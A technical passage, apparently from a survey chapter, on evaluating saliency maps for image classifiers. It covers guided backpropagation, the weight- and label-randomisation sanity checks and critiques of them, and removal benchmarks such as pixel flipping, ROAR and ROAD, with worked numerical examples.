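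Their illustration of saturation is less convincing. It tracks how the chosen layer's activations change as the input moves from a baseline to the photograph. This measures flattening before the layer, but Grad-CAM's gradient covers only what comes after it. Because the method both changes the baseline and adds smoothing, a better score may not come from fixing saturation.

A more recent benchmark, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026), tested maps for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. It compared averaged gradients with element-wise products and with a method that masks squares of the image and records the drop in the network's confidence. The masking method's highest-scored pixels did the most damage when hidden. Element-wise products were the fastest to compute and the most stable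 under small changes to the image. Averaged gradients did best when pixels were added back to a blank image, a test that tends to favour broad maps.

Combining element-wise products with masking caused a larger drop in the deletion test than element-wise products alone in all 17 runs that compared them. Some of that advantage is built in, because the masking method and the deletion test both hide parts of the image and measure the same drop. Sakib and colleagues did not measure saturation, so their results do not show how often it distorts Grad-CAM's weights in practice.

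## Guided backpropagation and the randomisation tests

Guided backpropagation modifies the plain gradient by using a stricter rule for passing slopes back through ReLUs. Its maps are among the sharpest that any attribution method produces. But in 2018 two groups of researchers found that the maps hardly change with the class they are supposed to explain, or even when random weights replace the trained ones. One group proposed two randomisation tests to detect such maps. These tests became a common check on new methods, but other researchers have challenged how they measure similarity, which images they use and what they randomise.

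### Three rules for a ReLU

Guided backpropagation grew out of the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. According to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), deconvolution began as an algorithm for learning image features without labels. Zeiler and Fergus adapted it in 2013 to trace the activity of units inside a classifier back to the pixels. A year later, Springenberg and colleagues used a modified version of the technique to see what their all-convolutional network had learned, and called this version guided backpropagation.

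The plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all multiply by the same weights on the way back. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, they differ only at the ReLUs. The plain gradient passes a slope back if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores the forward pass and lets a slope through if the slope itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. For four ReLUs, the rules work out as follows:

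| Input to the ReLU | Slope from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient column gives the true derivative of the class score. A negative gradient at a unit means that more activity there would lower the score. Guided backpropagation removes negative gradients at every layer, so it discards evidence against the class.

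This can make two classes look the same. Suppose two active ReLUs output $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the scores for two classes are $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1 - 5x_2$. The plain gradients are (1, −1) and (2, −5). Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0) and (2, 0), which become identical maps once each is rescaled for display.

Guided backpropagation's stricter rule does not help with saturation either. For $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU is off, so the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both give zero. At $x = 0.5$ the function is rising, and the plain gradient is correctly 1. But the slope passed back to the ReLU is −1 at every $x$, and guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both discard negative slopes. They therefore give $x$ a score of zero everywhere, even where the plain gradient works.

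### How dropping negative slopes recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that the sharp pictures are partial copies of the photograph. A tiny example shows the mechanism. Take a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters respond to the patch with 1 and switch their ReLUs on, while the other two respond with −1 and stay off. Let each filter occur twice, once with a slope of 1 arriving from above and once with a slope of −1. Every ReLU that passes its slope adds the slope times its filter to the map:

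| Method | Filters that contribute | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The two active filters, each with slopes 1 and −1 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | All four filters, with slope 1 | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | The two active filters, with slope 1 | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch with its values doubled. The active filters point roughly towards the patch, so their average does too. The plain gradient doesn't recover the patch because half of the slopes are negative, and the deconvnet doesn't because it includes the inactive filters.

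Nie and colleagues proved the same thing for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one dense layer. With enough filters, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image whatever the class, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet give random noise. Smaller filters reduce the number needed, and for filters covering 3 × 3 colour pixels, on the order of a thousand bring the error below 0.1. The effect is therefore strong in convolutional networks, where each unit takes input from a small patch. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes input from the whole image, even 70,000 hidden units recovered a small image less well than 64 convolutional filters did.

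Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. The largest value usually comes from an active unit, so the backward pass mostly skips the inactive ones. The match is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet maps. Both methods reproduced the fine detail of a photograph when applied to a VGG-16 network with random weights.

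Training changes which parts of the photograph appear in the map. The first layer of a trained network consists largely of edge filters, which do not respond to uniform areas, so blank background drops out and outlines remain. Later layers filter out more patches. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering barely depends on the class, even though the result looks like a careful drawing of the object. They compared the maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and the plain gradient's maps differed far more than those of the other two methods. When a tiny alteration to a picture of a panda changed VGG-16's classification to "busby", the plain gradient map changed drastically and the guided one stayed almost the same.

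The theorem covers only random weights. For trained networks, the argument rests partly on the observation that the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first dense layer had very similar distributions. But the experiments support the argument, and Sixt and colleagues' finding that modified backward passes converge to a fixed pattern also leads to the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues overstate their case only when they call the maps unrelated to the network's decisions, because the trained convolutional layers that determine which patches survive also shape the decision.

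### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained networks. They suspected that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture largely determines those features. Later that year they expanded the work into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which introduced two tests.

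The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. In the main version, the cascade, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked down, computing a new map after each step, until no learned weights remained. In the other version, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest. A method that depends on what the network has learned should give a different map.

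The second test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. Training continues until the new network matches the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. It can only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when random diagnoses replace the real ones in training, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

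The networks ranged from Inception v3 on ImageNet, scrambled in 17 steps, to small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST digits and for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Another network, Inception v4, had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- The Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest score, with the signs kept.
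- The same correlation after taking absolute values.
- Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

They used the last two only for ImageNet. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.005 of zero.

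The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the cascade, their maps showed no change on any network, however many layers were randomised. For one bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained Inception v4 and a completely randomised one were practically indistinguishable. After label shuffling, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only the map from the shuffled-label model would probably have accepted it.

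Selvaraju and colleagues added detail to Grad-CAM by multiplying its coarse map by the guided backpropagation map, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM map can brighten or dim whole regions, but all the fine lines come from guided backpropagation, which recovers them from the photograph regardless of the network's weights.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. Measured by structural similarity on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, and both scored among the highest of the methods compared. Smooth blobs on a coarse grid tend to resemble each other locally even when their positions differ somewhat.

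### Edges from an untrained filter

Of all the methods tested, guided backpropagation and its variants gave the maps most similar to the output of an edge detector. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before.

They also showed that convolution alone can produce edges. Consider a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ across a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them all up. The slope at pixel $(i, j)$ is

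$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. The slope therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. Across a uniform area the same ones are on everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and a line appears. Nobody has to train the filter for this to happen, and it applies to the plain gradient as well. In a deep random network, though, the plain gradient comes out as noise, so this mechanism explains the edges in shallow networks better than those in Inception v3.

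### Whether the signs count

After several steps of cascading randomisation on Inception v3, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with the original maps remained high. But when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Both results can come from the same scores. Take an image of five pixels with values (0, 0, 0, 5, 1) and multiply it by the gradients of two different networks:

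| | Gradient at the last two pixels | Scores for the five pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (0.4, −0.7) | (0, 0, 0, 2, −0.7) |
| Scrambled network | (−0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0, −3, 0.2) |

If the signs are ignored, both networks rank the fourth pixel first, the fifth second and the rest joint last, so the rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. The absolute values mostly reflect the photograph, which is the same for both networks.

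In *A Note about*, their reply to the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this case for Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, any network gives those pixels a score of zero, so their scores always match. Two lists of random positive numbers with zeros in the same half of their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8. With shared zeros in 80 per cent of positions, the correlation is about 0.98.

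They repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply at the first step and settled near 0.4. They traced this remaining correlation to the input as well, because multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers gives two results with an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

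Sundararajan and Taly also blamed how people draw the maps. Taking absolute values makes evidence for and against a class look the same. Completeness makes the total of the scores fall as the scrambled network loses confidence in the original label, but stretching each map to the full range of brightness hides this. They suggest showing positive and negative scores in separate colours. They claimed only that this experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, and they tested the method only on digits.

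*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the rank correlation both with and without signs, and the remaining disagreement is about how users read the heatmaps. The scores of Integrated Gradients clearly depend on the weights, but the usual unsigned heatmap shows an outline that would appear with any weights. Sundararajan and Taly agree that it is unclear how viewers interpret the difference.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the outline comes from the multiplication. They ran the cascade on an Inception network twice, once with standard Integrated Gradients and once without the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which leaves only the average gradient. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was about half what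 it was with the factor. Removing the multipliers from other methods, including DeepLIFT, also made them sensitive to the scrambling. The averages cover only ten images, but the effect is large.

In a language model, by contrast, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews, which represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers. They added up the scores over each list to get one score per word. Integrated Gradients stayed sensitive because the positive and negative terms largely cancel in the sum and the list has no visible outline to preserve.

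They recommend looking at a map both with and without the multiplier. Without it, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, so that version is not simply better.

Another way to pass the tests is to change the pixel scores directly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces a competition between labels, which uses the gradients of all the class scores to decide which pixels to set to zero in the map for the chosen label. With this change, gradient × input and LRP both pass. The competition may well remove irrelevant pixels, but passing the tests is not evidence that it does.

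### Images with a single object

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both produce maps of the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so the maps may be similar because of the task and not the attribution method. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

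They built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from an untrained one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both were right 99 per cent of the time.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one from a fixed group of five classes. It was right about 77 per cent of the time.

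Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the digit for the digit network and the shape for the shape network, while its maps for a random network matched neither. In the espresso example, the trained network's map covered only the coffee, while the random network's map covered both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the weights to some extent, which agrees with the filtering of patches that Nie and colleagues described. It is weaker as a defence of the method. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without measuring their similarity, and their tasks test only whether a map can find the right object. A map that highlights the espresso could still look the same whether the class being explained is "espresso" or "ice cream". Passing one task also does not cancel a failure on another, so the map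 for the bone-age network is still one that a random network would also have produced.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if both methods can pass the test on a suitable task, the test gives no reason to prefer either. They suggest comparing methods on tasks with a known answer.

### What scrambling from the top preserves

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested saliency methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scored patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this measure than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but the weight-scrambling test reversed the order. Several of these researchers had also developed LRP, so they had a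 stake in the answer, but their explanation for the reversal does not depend on that.

Part of the explanation is that noise lowers the similarity score. Structural similarity includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose the maps before and after scrambling have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so the factor is about 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to both maps leaves the covariance alone and doubles the variances, and the factor drops to 0.25. The method now seems twice as sensitive to the weights, although the only thing that changed is the noise. Binder and colleagues proved that among maps whose covariance is not negative, pure noise gets the best possible score. This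 favours the speckled plain gradient over every smoother method.

Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Strong features also tend to stay strong. Suppose two units with activations of 10 and 1 both get random weights. If the larger one contributes positively to the sum in the next layer, the chance that the smaller one contributes at least as much is only about 3 per cent. In a network with skip connections, scrambling a single layer may hardly matter, because most of the signal goes around it. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so it was correct for an LRP map to stay nearly the same.

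These arguments are convincing for the early steps of the cascade and for scrambling one layer at a time, but they do not cover the cascade's last step, where no trained layer remains. Guided backpropagation still gave the same picture of the bone X-ray at that step, and image recovery explains this better than anything the lower layers had preserved.

The blurring experiment also needs an edge detector as a control. Blurring removes the edges and fine texture that guided backpropagation recovers from the photograph, so an edge detector might do well too. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have flaws, since the altered pictures are partly implausible. They accept that a map should respond to changes in the weights, but recommend using the scrambling test only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

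### Detectors, agents and revised tests

The same method can pass on one network and do badly on another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that draw boxes around objects. They rated the maps of the scrambled networks by eye for 15 detections. All four combinations got the same high rating on EfficientDet-D0 and the same lower rating on SSD, an older detector. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where guided backpropagation rated well below Integrated Gradients.

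EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation on it is the same as the plain gradient, and passing the test there is not evidence for the method's special rule for ReLUs. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their structural similarity even though the pattern moved across the image. Structural similarity can therefore be too high when the maps share a regular artefact, just as it can be too low when they are noisy.

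Researchers also use the tests to check a method before interpreting its maps. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of a network that plays Minecraft, first confirmed that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad passed both tests on that network. The maps then suggested that the network looks at a tree while chopping it, and that from a distance it looks more at the leaves than the trunk. Because both methods passed, their maps are unlikely to be mere outlines of the screen. But the tests could not confirm that the network relied on the leaves, and the study treats the maps only as additional support for its other experiments.

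Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the weight-scrambling test with two variants. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. Efficient MPRT measures whether the map becomes more complex after scrambling, instead of comparing two maps. It scrambles the whole network at once, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the layers. They report that both variants are more reliable than the original. An expanded version of the paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), keeps the requirement that maps respond to the weights.

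The variants address Binder and colleagues' objections to the similarity measure and the partial scrambling, but a rise in complexity may not be the right sign of sensitivity. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation recovers more of the photograph from a random VGG-16 than from a trained one, because the random filters let every patch through. That could also count as a rise in complexity, even though the random network's map would just be a better copy of the input.

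### What a pass and a failure prove

If a map fails a randomisation test, it cannot support claims about what the network has learned, at least for that network and those images. If the trained network and a completely random one give the same map, the map cannot reveal a bug in the trained weights. A failure can be misleading in two cases. The scrambled network may still compute much the same thing, as with the ResNet's skip connections, or the picture may contain only one object, so that highlighting it is correct for both networks. A tester can rule out the first case by checking how much the outputs changed, and the second by using images with more than one object.

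Passing these tests shows much less than failing them. A method could ignore the photograph, use the network's weights to seed a random number generator, and print the numbers as a heatmap. Changing one weight would change the whole map, so the method would get a nearly perfect score on the weight-scrambling test while explaining nothing. The plain gradient also passes, even though it misses saturated features. A map must be sensitive to the weights to be faithful, but the tests don't check whether it highlights the pixels the network used or ranks them correctly.

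It therefore makes sense to interpret a method's results only if they pass such tests. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) takes this approach to reading concepts from a model's neurons, though not to saliency maps. It requires nine checks for each combination of model and test material. Two of them compare the reading with what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the result. The other seven only describe the conditions under which the reading holds.

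## Tests that remove pixels or plant the answer

To check directly whether a map highlights the pixels the network used, researchers either remove the highest-scored pixels and run the network again, or build data and networks in which they know which features matter.

### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues flipped individual pixels of handwritten digits between black and white. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each photograph into 9 × 9-pixel squares, ranked them by their heatmap scores, and replaced them one at a time with random colours, starting with the highest-ranked. After each replacement they ran the unchanged classifier and recorded the class score $f$. Such tests are called pixel flipping.

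Their summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ replacements. Suppose the score falls from 10 to 6, 4 and then 3 under one ranking, and from 10 to 9, 8 and then 3 under another. Both end at 3, but the first has an AOPC of 4.25 and the second 2.5, because the first ranks the important squares higher.

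Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet and the scene collections MIT Places and SUN397. They replaced 100 squares per photograph, or 15.7 per cent of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and the deconvnet came second. The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking on SUN397 but better than random, at least initially, on MIT Places. The team attributed this difference to using a classifier trained on MIT Places for both collections, which made its gradients less reliable on the unfamiliar SUN397 images.

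All five researchers had helped develop LRP. They argued that the test does not favour LRP, because nothing in the test depends on relevance adding up to the score. That seems right, but the test still suits some methods better than others. A gradient describes a tiny change in a particular direction, while the test replaces whole squares with arbitrary colours. The team acknowledged that gradient maps address a slightly different problem.

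They also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good map is simple. LRP's maps averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes as JPEGs, and the gradient's averaged 22 to 25. File size measures visual appeal rather than faithfulness, since a blank map would have the smallest file.

### Retraining on the damaged images

In pixel flipping, the class score may fall merely because the network has never seen a photograph covered in squares of coloured noise.

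Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They took a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly and replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information had survived, so most of the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

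They therefore built the retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

A lower final accuracy means a better ranking. The two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector), do not use the network.

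Hooker and colleagues ran the experiment on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels. They also ran a companion test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, but the methods differed little on it. The two tests required 540 modified datasets and, with five ResNet-50s trained on each, about 2,700 training runs.

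These are the accuracies, in per cent, after removing 90 per cent of the pixels:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
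| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The methods in the last three rows average or combine 15 noisy gradient maps. On ImageNet, the random ranking left 63.5 per cent accuracy, the plain gradient 66.8, Integrated Gradients 68.2, guided backpropagation 70.4 and SmoothGrad-Squared 11.1.

Removing the pixels that the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked highest usually reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did even worse, since deleting the top nine tenths of its ranking lowered a Food-101 classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level, but this slightly overstates the result. With 10 per cent of pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random, leaving accuracy at 58.5 per cent against 60.1 on Birdsnap and 80.1 against 80.7 on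 Food-101.

### Why the rankings lost to chance

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a random tenth of the pixels still gives a coarse version of the whole picture. This explains why removing pixels at random does so little damage, but not why removing them by gradient does even less.

The likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, from most positive to most negative. Suppose four pixels have slopes of 5, 0.1, −0.1 and −5. Removing the first three leaves the pixel with a slope of −5, even though the network is as sensitive to it as to the first pixel removed. If strong slopes of both signs tend to lie on the object, the last tenth of a photograph's pixels will contain more of the object than a random tenth would. SmoothGrad may make this worse by averaging away stray slopes in the background, so that the lowest-ranked pixels fall on the object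 more reliably.

Hooker and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their results from squaring the scores before ranking them. Squaring ranks the scores in the same order as dropping their signs. It made all three basic methods slightly better than random, and with 90 per cent of pixels removed it improved guided backpropagation by 8.4 percentage points. The gain also supports Smilkov and colleagues' choice to drop the signs on ImageNet.

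### Squaring before averaging

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slope from each noisy copy before averaging. For one pixel with slopes $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and mean slope $\bar{g}$,

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2 = \bar{g}^2 + \text{Var}(g)$$

Suppose one pixel has slopes of 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies, and another has a slope of 1 in all of them. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, but SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, so the order reverses. The squared version gives high values to pixels that strongly affect the class score, even if the direction of the effect keeps changing. Its value for each pixel is the variance of the slopes plus the square of their mean, and VarGrad keeps only the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did about equally well because in many images the squared mean is much smaller than the variance.

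The squared version does not appear in the SmoothGrad paper, but it was the default in the published code. Anyone who ran that code with its default settings would have used a different method from the one in the paper, with very different results on ROAR.

Squaring a single map brought only a small gain, so the large gain requires both squaring and averaging. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Removing a compact region does more damage because it removes a pixel together with the neighbours that could substitute for it. The researchers did not determine why the two methods produce compact regions. One possibility is that squared slopes are never negative, so averaging them fills the gaps between specks instead of cancelling the specks out.

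VarGrad ranks high on ROAR but gives every input of a linear model a score of zero, so a high rank on ROAR does not make a method faithful in general.

### What a different network can show

ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not of the network that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses generated images as attribution baselines, points out that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model.

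Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration shows the difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four contain the signal $z$ that determines the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. They trained a least-squares model and then removed features, starting with the twelve that carry no signal, an order they called the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they removed the first of the four informative features. They concluded that ROAR had correctly identified the ranking as bad.

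But the original model almost certainly used those twelve features. They reveal the shared noise $\eta$, and a least-squares model gives them weight to subtract that noise from the other four. Removing them breaks the subtraction, so the early fall in accuracy at least partly reflected the model's real dependence on them.

Three features are enough to show this. Let $x_1 = z + \eta$, $x_2 = -z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, and suppose the network computes $x_1 - x_3$, which equals $z$. If we remove $x_3$, the network outputs $z + \eta$ and makes mistakes. A network retrained without $x_3$ can compute $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, which also equals $z$, and make no mistakes. A map that gave $x_3$ a high score would be right about the first network, but that score would worsen its ROAR result because the retrained network does not need $x_3$.

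Hooker and colleagues accept that redundant inputs can make a good ranking score badly. They therefore remove pixels at several levels, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once the last redundant copy is gone. They argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model. On this view, a good ROAR result is stronger evidence than a bad one, so the plain gradient's failure is weaker evidence against it than it appears from the table.

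### The shape and smoothness of the hole

Since ROAR paints every removed pixel the same colour, the new network can detect where pixels are missing. If a map covers a bird exactly, the hole has the outline of a bird, and the network can learn to recognise birds by their outlines. Accuracy then stays high even though the map marked the right pixels. Rong and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 and proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours to make the hole harder to detect. ROAD also needs much less computation because it skips the retraining.

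Smoothness can distort the results in the other direction. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, transformed finished maps without using the model or the data. Such a step cannot add information about the model, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks, which they found on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200) and also in ROAD.

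The theorem leaves open whether blurring could make a map more useful. A blurred map may rank regions better than a speckled one even though it contains no more information, just as a sorted list can be easier to use than an unsorted one. Song and colleagues claim only that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that a map carries more information about the model, and their experiments establish this.

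Two smaller ROAR experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70 per cent of them were gone. Grad-CAM's ranking lowered it much more. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps. Their own method had been slightly behind, and it caught up when they smoothed its maps too. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM also significantly outperformed most other methods, while Integrated Gradients did poorly despite its axioms. RectGrad, the stricter version of guided backpropagation, performed about the same as guided backpropagation.

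SmoothGrad-Squared removes compact regions, so blur bias may explain part of its lead too, but is unlikely to explain all of it. A Food-101 accuracy of 8 per cent means that the images retained almost no useful information, even in the shapes of the holes.

### Metrics that disagree

Removal tests involve many choices, such as which colour replaces a pixel and how many pixels to remove at a time. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues found that researchers calculated metrics based on these tests inconsistently, that the differences could change the results considerably, and that the metrics were often statistically unreliable for individual maps. They concluded that using these metrics to rank methods may not give trustworthy results.

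*Playing the Network Backward* evaluates the same maps on several metrics. The table below is for a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet weights and 565 photographs from 50 classes, each with a mask marking the object's pixels. The pointing game measures how often the brightest point of the map falls on the object. For pixel flipping, the researchers ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, replaced them with the image's mean, and averaged the class score over the first 5 or 20 per cent of the removals. For patch removal, they removed 39 × 39-pixel squares in order of their total score and averaged the class score over the whole sequence. They did not retrain the network after removing pixels in either test.

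| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Flipping, first 5% (lower is better) | Flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Patch removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 6.33 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.635 | 6.27 | 5.83 | 4.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 6.05 | 5.17 | 4.43 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.727 | 5.97 | 5.29 | 4.52 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.775 | 5.94 | 5.14 | 4.32 |
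| LRP, gamma rule | 0.842 | 5.69 | 4.53 | 3.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 6.42 | 6.15 | 4.34 |

The gamma rule is a later version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

SmoothGrad improved the pointing game score a great deal but the first pixel-flipping score only slightly. This is partly because the pointing game depends on a single pixel, so one stray speck in the background is enough to cause a miss, and SmoothGrad removes such specks. The share of the map's total score that fell on the object rose much less, from 0.481 to 0.549. The first pixel-flipping score also covers only the start of the removals, when most of the photograph is still intact. Over the first 20 per cent, SmoothGrad's advantage grew from 0.28 to 0.74.

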